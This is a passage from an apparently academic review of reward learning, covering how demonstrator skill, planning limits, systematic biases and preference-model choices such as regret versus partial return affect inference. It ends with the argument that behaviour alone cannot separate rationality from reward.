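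ILEED used a single skill level for each demonstrator in all of these tests, because letting skill vary by state did not help. State-dependent skill helped only in a simulation with three tasks in a row and three demonstrators, each of whom was an expert at one task and acted almost entirely at random on the others. ILEED with state-dependent skill scored 0.70 in that simulation, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.19 for ILEED with one skill level per demonstrator.

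Beliaev and colleagues also fitted ILEED to chess endgames, with players divided into five groups by rating. The estimated skill rose with each rating group, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest.

### From a policy to a reward

A policy cannot go straight into the joint objective, which needs a reward function to score comparisons as well. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, infer a person's reward weights $\theta$ and expertise together. They measure expertise by a temperature, so a high value means a novice. In terms of its inverse, $\beta$, the likelihood of a demonstration $\xi$ is

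$$P(\xi\mid\theta,\beta)=\prod_t e^{\beta[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)]},\qquad V(s)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward of an action plus the expected, discounted $V$ of the state it leads to. The robot starts with a belief over pairs $(\theta,\beta)$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each demonstration. Both quantities can differ from person to person, and nothing links one person's estimate to another's.

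The logarithm in $V$ makes $V$ larger when there are several ways to proceed. Suppose a robot can take a corridor with one path worth 3, or cross an open square by any of ten paths worth 1 each. At $\beta=1$, the model gives the square a probability of 0.58. At $\beta=10$, it gives the corridor nearly all the probability. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues value this feature because people with the same goal may reach it in different ways. It also makes the model treat novices as attracted to open spaces, much as the Boltzmann model gives more probability to an answer with many paraphrases.

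In tests with simulated people steering a robot through areas with different traffic rules, assuming the wrong level of expertise made the regret of the inferred reward about a hundred times higher than inferring expertise and preferences jointly. This was a severe mistake, because the assumed values were at least five times too high or too low. The joint method also had the right answer among its candidates, which were at most 20 sets of preferences and six levels of expertise. When the right answer was missing, regret was about six times higher. The robot usually placed people in the right broad class of expertise after five demonstrations, but needed about fifteen to estimate their preferences well.

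IRLEED, the method of Beliaev and Pedarsani, pools demonstrators by giving them a shared reward. If actions have predictable results, demonstrator $i$ produces path $\xi$ with probability

$$P_i(\xi)\propto\exp\big(\beta_i\,(\theta+\varepsilon_i)\cdot\Phi(\xi)\big).$$

The features $\Phi(\xi)$ are totals along the path, as in DemPref. Each person has a precision $\beta_i$ and a deviation $\varepsilon_i$, which represents what they wrongly seek or avoid. The gradient for the shared weights is

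$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\sum_i\beta_i\big(\tilde\Phi_i-\bar\Phi_i\big),$$

where $\tilde\Phi_i$ is the average of the features in person $i$'s demonstrations and $\bar\Phi_i$ is the average that the model predicts. Precise demonstrators therefore influence the shared reward more. Ordinary reward learning treats all demonstrations as the work of one expert, and Beliaev and Pedarsani show that the resulting policy earns only as much as the average demonstrator.

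The flexibility makes the reward ambiguous, because a person's behaviour depends only on the product $\beta_i(\theta+\varepsilon_i)$. We can add any vector to $\theta$ and subtract it from every $\varepsilon_i$ without changing the predictions. $\theta$ could even be zero, with the deviations accounting for everyone's behaviour. IRLEED discourages this with a penalty on the squared size of the deviations. If the reward is linear and we hold the precisions fixed, the smallest penalty makes $\theta$ the average of everybody's apparent weights, $\theta+\varepsilon_i$. Mistakes in opposite directions then cancel, but a mistake that all the demonstrators share stays in the reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that their method recovers the true reward.

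In simulated grid worlds, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from ordinary reward learning. For two Atari games, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined demonstrations by a trained program with recordings of people. On the combined data, IRLEED beat the same algorithm without demonstrator models by 17% and ILEED by 41%. But the human players were skilled, and their recordings were hard to use because the colours and frame rate differed from the simulator's. The Atari result shows that modelling each source can help with mismatched data, but it doesn't show that this helps with unskilled people. Outside the grid worlds, Beliaev and Pedarsani did not check whether the recovered reward was right.

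### Limits on planning

A person can know what they want and move precisely, yet miss a good option because they don't think far enough ahead. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when it is easy to find. When the walls of a maze make the route to the orange star hard to work out, the person heads for the blue one, although the orange star is no further away than before. The Boltzmann model cannot explain this change because it considers only the value of each option, not the effort of finding it.

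Their alternative replaces the coefficient with a budget $k$, the number of steps for which the person runs a planning procedure:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\sum_k p_i(k)\,\pi(a\mid s;r,k).$$

Each person or group $i$ has its own distribution $p_i$ over budgets, and everybody shares the reward $r$. The sum would take a lot of computation if the planner had to start again for each budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using *anytime algorithms*, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. One run of 20 steps then also gives the answers for all smaller budgets.

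The model was tested on three tasks. In the first, simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits of unknown value. In the second, people described one of three coloured patches so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker with no budget describes the patch on its own, while one with a larger budget also considers how the listener might misunderstand. The third task was to predict people's chess moves with a tree search of varying length. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the agent's move, the intended colour or the player's move.

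| Task | Budget model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 44% | 20% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The comparison model for mazes and colours was a Boltzmann model. The one for chess varied how far the search explored moves that looked natural at first sight. The budget model did far better than the comparison model only in the mazes, where the simulated agents behaved exactly as the budget model assumes. On colours grouped by difficulty, it did slightly worse than a purely literal model, which scored 83.3%.

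The inferred budgets tracked skill and difficulty better than these scores suggest. In the mazes, the model recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann coefficients hardly differed between agents. In the colour game, the model inferred that speakers thought about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and that the weakest players never did. In chess, the budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. The effect of time is the most persuasive evidence, because a time limit restricts how long someone can plan.

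For reward learning, the evidence is thinner. Winning was the known goal in chess, and Jacob and colleagues learned the value of positions from about six million moves before they fitted any budgets. Only the mazes required the model to infer what the agents wanted. They attribute its remaining errors there to mistakes in the inferred rewards, which are exactly what reward learning needs to get right. (Some errors were unavoidable, since the agents also chose partly at random.)

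### Demonstrators who are still learning

In all the models so far, a person's skill is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies someone who receives a reward after each action and improves over time, such as a viewer finding out which films they like. An observer sees the actions but not the rewards. What the observer can infer about the person's preferences depends on how the person improves.

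One possible assumption is that the person has *no regret*, meaning that their average shortfall from always taking the best action shrinks to zero:

$$\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t)\le f(T),\qquad \frac{f(T)}{T}\to 0.$$

The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by copying their previous action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most $1+f(T)$. A similar result holds when there are many states.

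But under this assumption, no method can guarantee recovery of the rest of the reward function. Suppose the person takes the first action every time. They have no regret whether only that action has value or all actions are equally good. The observer sees the same behaviour in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong in at least one of them, however long the person continues. As people improve, they reveal less about the options they have stopped choosing.

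The alternative assumption is that the person follows the Boltzmann model with a constant $\beta$ and an estimated reward $\hat r_t$ that approaches the true one. The total error in $\hat r_t$ may grow, but more slowly than the number of choices. Under this assumption, practice improves what the person knows about the reward but does not make their choices less random.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse a simple way to recover the reward in this case. The method counts how often the person has taken each action and treats the frequencies as Boltzmann probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' frequencies, divided by $\beta$, estimates the gap between their rewards.

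Suppose that three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0, and that $\beta=1$. The person chooses at random for the first 100 rounds and then knows the true rewards. After 1,000 rounds, the gap between the best and worst actions, estimated from the expected choice frequencies, is 1.71 instead of 2. After 10,000 rounds, it is 1.97, because the early choices are only 1% of the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer's average error shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ if the person's total error grows no faster than $\sqrt T$ and no action becomes too rare. They prove a similar result for many states, giving more weight to states that the person visits often.

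The observer must know $\beta$ to do this. A wrong value only rescales the reward, which is harmless until comparisons enter the fit.

### A novice and an expert with the same goal

The models differ in the mistakes they predict a novice will make. Suppose three paths lead from a junction. One leads to a prize worth 3 that is visible only after two moves, another has a prize worth 1 just ahead, and the third goes over a cliff with a reward of −10. An expert takes the path to the distant prize under every model. The table gives the probability that each kind of novice takes each path. The noise in the first two rows is set so that both novices take the best path equally often.

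| Novice | Distant prize | Near prize | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILEED, skill 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Boltzmann, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| Plans one move ahead | 0 | 1 | 0 |

ILEED models a novice who makes disastrous errors as often as mild ones. The Boltzmann novice, which both reward-learning methods assume if we ignore IRLEED's deviations, almost never goes over the cliff. A demonstrator who plans only one move ahead chooses wrongly every time, so collecting more of their demonstrations does not help. A no-regret learner may behave in any of these ways at first but must eventually take the best path almost every time.

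IRLEED can also account for someone who always takes the near prize, by giving them a deviation that makes it seem more valuable than the distant one. We can distinguish the two explanations by moving the larger prize next to the junction. Someone with a short planning budget will then take the larger prize, while someone whose deviation applies to the prizes themselves will still take the smaller one.

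### When demonstrators want different things

ILEED assumes a single best policy, so it treats a minority goal as a lack of skill, just as a shared reward made annotators with minority tastes look careless. If 70 people deliberately turn left at a junction and 30 turn right, the 30 get a skill of zero there. Because skill depends on the state, the 30 can still count as experts elsewhere, provided that $f$ distinguishes this junction from the places where everyone agrees.

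IRLEED produces a compromise instead. Suppose everyone likes smooth driving equally, but 70 people like speed and 30 dislike it just as much, so their weights on smoothness and speed are (1, 1) and (1, −1) respectively. If they all have the same precision, the shared weights are (1, 0.4), a mild liking for speed that nobody has. The individual deviations preserve what each person wants, but IRLEED models them as errors.

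Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' method can handle different goals because it fits each person separately, but this also means that one person's demonstrations cannot help to interpret another's. The candidates for $\theta$ also have a fixed overall size, so the method cannot distinguish an expert who hardly cares which route the robot takes from a novice who cares a great deal.

A model with latent budgets and a shared reward treats someone who prefers the near prize as someone who cannot see the distant one. Giving each person their own reward would allow for both possibilities, but to tell them apart we would have to watch the same person in easy and hard mazes. The results on learning demonstrators concern one person at a time, so different people need not have the same goal, but each person's goal must stay fixed. Someone who comes to enjoy a different kind of film while exploring would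 break that assumption.

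## What if people's errors are systematic rather than random?

A demonstrator who plans only one move ahead has a *systematic bias*, which means they err in the same direction each time. People also overrate their chances, fear losses more than they value equal gains, and judge a clip of behaviour by something other than the reward it contains. A learner that treats such a bias as random noise will mistake part of the bias for what the person wants.

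### Biases as changes to the planner

A perfect planner values each state by the best it can do from there. Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and let the discount factor $\gamma$ shrink rewards that come later. The values then satisfy the *Bellman equation*,

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

A computer can solve the equation by starting with $V=0$ everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models each bias as a change to one part of this calculation, while what the person really wants stays the same.

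| Bias | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | Lower $\gamma$, or stop after $h$ rounds |
| Optimism ($\omega>0$) or pessimism ($\omega<0$) | Multiply each outcome's probability by $e^{\omega[r+\gamma V(s')]}$, then rescale so that they add up to 1 |
| Illusion of control ($n>1$) | Raise each probability to the power $n$, then rescale |
| Loss aversion | Count a gain $r$ as $\log(1+r)$ and a loss of size $r$ as $-c\log(1+r)$ |

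Some biases are hard to express this way. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes people who prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30, but a month later take \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow. Economists explain such reversals by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value falls steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that. Chan and colleagues' version divides $r+V(s')$ by $1+kV(s')$, which gives a hyperbolic curve but can't produce the reversal, because postponing both payments by a day applies the same increasing function to both values and so never changes their order.

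No value of $\beta$ can reproduce a bias that reverses the order of a person's options in some situations but not others, because $\beta$ either preserves the order everywhere or reverses it everywhere. Suppose someone can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble with even chances of winning 4 and losing 10. The gamble is worth −3 on average. An optimist with $\omega=0.1$ puts the chance of winning at 80% and values the gamble at 1.23, so they take it every time. The Boltzmann model gives the gamble a probability of $\sigma(-4\beta)$, which is at most one half for any $\beta$ of zero or more. A negative $\beta$ would fit this choice, but it would also predict that the person prefers a sure 1 to a sure 4, which the optimist does not, because optimism has no effect on sure rewards.

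### What a known bias reveals

Chan and colleagues tested whether a perfectly rational person is the easiest to learn from. They simulated people with each bias and gave the learner an exact model of the bias, including its strength. They used 20 small random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner finally assigns to the true reward.

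For every bias except loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias made the person more informative than a rational one. With paths of 30 steps, the most informative person was an optimist with $\omega=3.16$. This comparison favors the biases because it takes the best of many strengths for each. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

On a small grid of slippery ice, for example, an optimist can reveal more than a rational person. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. There are two prizes, and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. In certain squares near a hole, a rational person steps away from the hole whether the prizes are worth 4 and 1 or 1 and 4, because avoiding the hole matters more than the difference between the prizes. The optimist underestimates the danger and heads straight for the larger prize,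 which means going up in one case and down in the other. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the optimist's move gives the learner one bit of information, while the rational person's move gives none.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a driver merges between two cars. The driver had one of four preferences about speed, so there were two bits to learn. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four preferences, so the learner gained less than 0.01 bits. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, they left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and the learner gained one bit.

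Random errors can also be informative about the size of the reward gap between two options, which is why a noisier annotator is sometimes worth asking. A Boltzmann chooser picks the worse option more often when the gap is small, while a rational person picks the better option whatever the gap.

A learner that only has to act in the same situation doesn't need this extra information, because it can copy the rational person. In the driving test, a second inference method learned the reward weights poorly from the driver who planned seven steps ahead, yet a car that optimised the learned weights still earned 86% of the best possible return. Chan and colleagues started that method's search at the true weights, so the test was easier than real use. The extra information matters when the robot faces new situations or has to make trade-offs that the person never faced.

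### What goes wrong when the learner assumes noise

All of this requires the learner to model the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues gave the learner a Boltzmann model with $\beta=10$ instead, inference became much worse, and in some cases keeping the prior would have been better than updating on the behaviour.

The gamble shows how that can happen. Suppose the learner doesn't know whether the winning prize is worth 4 or 14, and considers them equally likely at first. The true value is 4, and the optimist takes the gamble. A learner with the right model knows the optimist would gamble either way, so it still gives each value a 50% probability. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta=1$ expects someone to gamble 73% of the time if the prize is worth 14 but only 2% if it is worth 4, so the probability it gives the true value drops to 2.4%. With $\beta=10$, that probability drops to about $4 \times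 10^{-18}$.

The loss therefore depends heavily on the coefficient, which Chan and colleagues did not fit. Ghosal and colleagues later found that fitting $\beta$ removes much of the loss for short-sighted people, but not for optimists.

The learner doesn't need a perfect model to do better than this. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that used the Boltzmann model. So did a learner that mistook one type of short-sightedness for another, assuming a low $\gamma$ for people who planned a fixed number of steps, or the reverse. But in these cases the learner had the direction of the error right, and a researcher may not know that direction for real people.

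### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner, to try to avoid choosing a bias themselves. The network takes a maze and a reward function and outputs a policy. Its layers imitate repeated applications of the Bellman equation, but training can change what they compute. Because the network is differentiable, they can hold its weights fixed and adjust the reward until the policy matches what the person did.

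Without further assumptions this can't work, since a strange enough planner can explain any behaviour under any reward. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. They then need one more assumption, and their two algorithms differ in what it is:

- *Some rewards are known.* The algorithm trains the planner on tasks where the researcher knows the reward. It then freezes the planner and infers the reward on the remaining tasks. This resembles the calibration that Ghosal and colleagues used for $\beta$, but with a whole planner to fit.
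- *People are close to optimal.* The algorithm trains the planner on simulated perfect behaviour, uses it to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

Each simulated person had one of five biases. Short-sighted people saw only nearby rewards. Overconfident people exaggerated the chance of the most likely result of a move, and underconfident people understated it. The other two kinds discounted future rewards hyperbolically. Naive people failed to foresee temptation and stopped at a small prize on the way to a large one, while sophisticated people took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the small prize. Each algorithm received 8,000 policies on 14-by-14 mazes.

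The table shows the true reward a perfect planner earns by optimising the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. Each figure is an average over the five biases. The first four columns use the neural network, trained either on a fixed assumption about people or on their behaviour.

| Simulated people | Assume perfect choice | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes near-perfect choice |
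|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 86.4 | 74.8 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 95.3 |
| Biased and noisy | 55.1 | 83.6 | 92.7 | 84.7 | 56.0 |

Across all the simulated people, including unbiased ones, the two algorithms averaged 89.5% and 86.4%, compared with 79.7% for the Boltzmann assumption and 67.0% for the assumption of perfect choice. From the table, most of this gain seems to have come from not having to know in advance whether people are noisy. When people were biased but not noisy, learning the planner did no better than assuming they were perfect. Learning a bias helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the algorithm with known rewards scored about 99%, compared with about 76% for the Boltzmann assumption.

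Replacing the exact planner with a neural network reduced the reward by more than learning the bias raised it. On people who were optimal, exact planning recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the two algorithms recovered 86.9% and 88.5%. Wrong assumptions also did little harm in this test. Shah and colleagues suspect that a learner that assumes perfection can work out which square is best as long as the person ends up there, and that it needs to know little else to do well.

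When no rewards were known, the algorithm had to start from a near-optimal planner. Without that step, it recovered only 2.6% of the possible reward, yet it predicted people's moves in new mazes better than with it. For optimal people, accuracy was 72.4% without the step and 63.6% with it. Good predictions therefore don't show that the learned reward is right. The network had learned a planner and a reward that fitted the behaviour together, but the reward was useless without that planner.

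### Errors that persist from one day to the next

A less ambitious approach is to model people's tendency to repeat their choices without specifying which mistakes they will repeat. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who takes a slightly longer route to work four days in a row. If the researcher already knows the reward, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shorter route on day five, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

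Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that a person makes one noisy choice of a whole policy and then sticks to it:

$$P(\pi)\propto\mu(\pi)\,e^{\beta J(\pi)}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $\mu$ sets how plausible each policy is before considering reward. In their experiments, $\mu$ favours policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same state. If two routes are equally good, the model initially gives each a probability of 50%. After a person takes one of them for one day, the model predicts the same route again with probability 86%, and after four days of the same choice, 95%.

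There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns a random vector into a policy, and reward it for producing policies that are both good and varied. They then train a second network on thousands of simulated episodes from these policies to predict the next action from the earlier ones.

They tested both models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in three kitchens. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a network trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen, although it had seen no human data before each episode, which lasted less than three minutes.

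The evidence on assistance is weaker. Laidlaw and Dragan trained artificial partners against each model of people and then paired them with a network that imitates human players. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model in all three kitchens. But partners that could remember the player's earlier moves did about as well as those that couldn't. The gain may therefore have come from practising with varied partners, not from adapting to one. (Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that partners with memory may simply be harder to train.)

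The reward was known in these experiments, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work. A small calculation suggests how habit would affect that inference. Suppose a commuter prefers one of two routes and has a 73% chance of choosing it. If each day is a separate choice, four days on the same route give odds of about 55 to 1 that the commuter prefers it. If the commuter chose once and then followed habit, the odds are 2.7 to 1 however many days we watch. A joint fit that treats habitual demonstrations as independent therefore gives them far too much weight relative to comparisons, just as an inflated $\beta_D$ would.

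The model still doesn't specify which way people tend to err. It always assigns higher probability to better policies, so it predicts that one person's errors will be consistent, but not that most people will make the same ones. If nearly everyone is short-sighted, it will still learn the wrong reward, though with less confidence from each person.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Comparisons can be systematically misread too, if the learner is wrong about what people are comparing. In robotics, annotators often watch two short clips, called segments, taken from longer attempts at a task. The usual model assumes that they judge a segment $\xi$ by its *partial return* $G(\xi)$, which is the sum of the rewards inside it:

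$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\sigma\big(G(\xi_1)-G(\xi_2)\big),\qquad G(\xi)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by *regret*, the total amount by which the segment's actions fall short of the best available ones:

$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\sigma\big(\mathrm{regret}(\xi_2)-\mathrm{regret}(\xi_1)\big),\qquad \mathrm{regret}(\xi)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

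$V^*$ is the value of a state under perfect play, and $Q^*$ is the value of taking a given action and playing perfectly afterwards. If actions have predictable results, the sum simplifies to $V^*(s_{\text{start}})-G(\xi)-V^*(s_{\text{end}})$. Regret therefore includes the values of the segment's start and end states, which partial return leaves out.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it arrives. One segment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people prefer the segment that moves towards the goal. A learner that assumes partial return can fit such answers only by wrongly inferring a reward for each step towards the goal.

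Luck also affects the models differently. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but if buying it was a bad decision, the purchase has positive regret whether the ticket wins or loses.

Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned \$50, hitting a sheep cost \$50 and each move had a small cost. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. The two models therefore gave people's answers a typical probability of 0.57 and 0.54, against 0.50 for a guess. They fitted a scale for each model, so the difference isn't due to a badly chosen coefficient. But even the better model left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

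Knox and colleagues then used each model to learn rewards from the same answers. With large samples, both models led to near-optimal behaviour, and the regret model usually did slightly better. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model reached near-optimal behaviour more often. They had collected some of the comparisons specifically to improve the partial-return model, and without those comparisons that model did worse than moving at random.

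If people compare equally long segments by their partial return, the total reward within each segment, their answers don't determine the zero point of reward. This matters in a game that can end early. Raising the reward of each step from −1 to +1 leaves the predicted answers unchanged, but the best behaviour changes from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers from people who follow the regret model determine which policies are optimal, but the proof doesn't show that people follow that model.

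The regret model assumes annotators can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when the task is hard for them. It also depends on $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which change whenever the estimated reward changes, so the learner has to keep solving the planning problem while it learns. Knox and colleagues use a fast approximation that combines the values of precomputed policies, and report that training was unstable even with a reward of only six features.

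In a joint fit, an advantage of regret over partial return is that the same quantity can explain both demonstrations and comparisons. The model of demonstrations in the previous section gives each move a log-probability of $\beta_D(Q-V)$, so a demonstration's log-probability is close to $-\beta_D$ times its regret. The two coefficients may still differ, and a $\beta_C$ fitted to partial returns can't be reused for regret, because differences in regret are on a different scale from differences in partial return.

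### Changing people instead of the model

If people don't judge segments the way the learner assumes, researchers can also try to change how people judge them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with a similar delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They wanted to change how people turn their goals into answers, without changing the goals.

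In one experiment, one group saw the regret of each segment and another saw its partial return, with about 40 people per group. Each group's answers moved towards the preference model based on the number it saw, and the rewards learned from those answers improved. Computing either number requires already knowing the reward, so the experiment only shows that people can be influenced.

Training is more practical. Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback. Again, both groups' answers moved towards the matching model. Reward learning improved in the regret group but got worse in the partial return group, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the gaps in what partial return can identify. Getting people to answer as a model assumes doesn't help if the model leaves out information the learner needs.

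A developer would have to train people on one task and then ask them about another whose reward is unknown. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved people to a new spaceship game, training in partial return still changed their answers, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve people's answers, because untrained people already followed the regret model more closely than trained people followed partial return.

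The simplest intervention was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to make people consider expected outcomes moved them significantly towards regret instead, so the effect of a new wording is hard to predict.

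The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group. Their significance tests compare individual answers, and each person gave dozens, so the $p$-values probably overstate the evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also judged the improvements in learned rewards by looking at curves, without a formal test.

### Biases in judgements of text

Most comparisons for language models are between complete answers to a single prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between regret and partial return largely disappears when there is only one decision to judge. They expect the difference to matter again when people compare long conversations or tasks with many steps.

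Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence of another bias, in which annotators who believe they are training a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it norms they think it should have. These answers are deliberate and consistent, so a low rationality coefficient, which treats answers as noisy, describes them badly. Horter and colleagues' method gives less weight to choices that look biased, but it doesn't predict what a biased person would choose either.

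An explicit model can do this by adding a term for the bias to the usual formula. Suppose annotators tend to favour whichever answer they see first. If $a$ appears first, the model becomes

$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(a)-r(b)]+c\big).$$

With $c=0.5$, people choose the first of two equally good answers 62% of the time, whereas the Boltzmann model predicts 50% for every $\beta$. A developer can easily measure this bias by showing the same pairs in both orders and seeing how much the choices change, because an answer's quality doesn't depend on where it appears on the screen.

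A bias towards long answers is harder to identify. Let $\ell$ be an answer's length, and replace $c$ with $\lambda\,[\ell(a)-\ell(b)]$. If the reward may also depend on length, with weight $\theta$, then length affects choices only through the sum $\beta\theta+\lambda$. Annotators who want longer answers therefore cannot be told apart by their comparisons from those who are merely swayed by length.

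## Can choices alone separate rationality from reward?

Comparisons cannot separate wanting longer answers from being swayed by them, and the same problem can arise with anything people choose. Suppose a person always picks A over B. They may like A and choose rationally. They may like B but choose irrationally, always taking what they like less. Or they may pick A out of habit and care about neither. All three explanations predict the same choices, however long we watch. But a helpful robot should bring A in the first case and B in the second, and it needn't bring either in the third.

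### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A planner $p$ turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $p(R)$, and a pair $(p,R)$ is *compatible* with a person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ that makes the pair compatible with $\pi$, because $p$ can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$.

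Observing the person more cannot help, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever a robot does with that knowledge, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

This is not very surprising, because a planner that ignores rewards is a strange model of a person. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. They then give three pairs that fit any policy $\pi$:

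| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for others |

Writing down any of these pairs takes a description of $\pi$ and a few extra lines of code. No compatible pair can be much simpler, because running its planner on its reward function produces $\pi$. These three pairs are therefore always among the simplest explanations, and none of them is useful for learning what the person wants.

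Simplicity also cannot separate a reward function from its negative. If a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ fit the behaviour, so do $-R$ and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying $p$. The two descriptions differ in length by at most a small constant.

Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if that constant is ten bits, it changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. The proof therefore doesn't show that the prior is evenly split between $R$ and $-R$, but which of them the prior favours depends on the programming language. A program that minimises a loss is about as natural as one that maximises a reward, and a learner that confuses the two will pursue what the person wants to avoid.

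Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the three in the table, in which case the prior would strongly favour the wrong explanations. They argue that a realistic planner has to include a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. These arguments support the conjecture but don't prove it. Even if it is false, the true pair only ties with the useless ones, so simplicity still does not select it.

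Other measures of complexity don't solve the problem. Penalising a program's running time leaves the useless pairs among the best. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, fails because each useless pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could then build new useless pairs by using one useless explanation in some situations and another elsewhere.

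### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that do not follow from observed behaviour. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confidence has convinced her that she will. Her call fits both explanations, even though they give her exactly opposite reward functions.

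If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether her code estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would help only if we knew what the variables in the code stood for. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. But to infer her goal from that, we would have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows, which is a normative assumption too.

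The impossibility result depends on allowing every conceivable planner. If we allow only Boltzmann planners with a positive coefficient, someone who picks A 95% of the time must prefer A. The model excludes people who seek what they dislike, and it gives someone who likes both options equally a 50% chance of picking each. The requirement that $\beta>0$ is therefore a normative assumption. So are the assumption that reliable annotators outnumber inverted ones and Shah and colleagues' assumption that people plan almost optimally.

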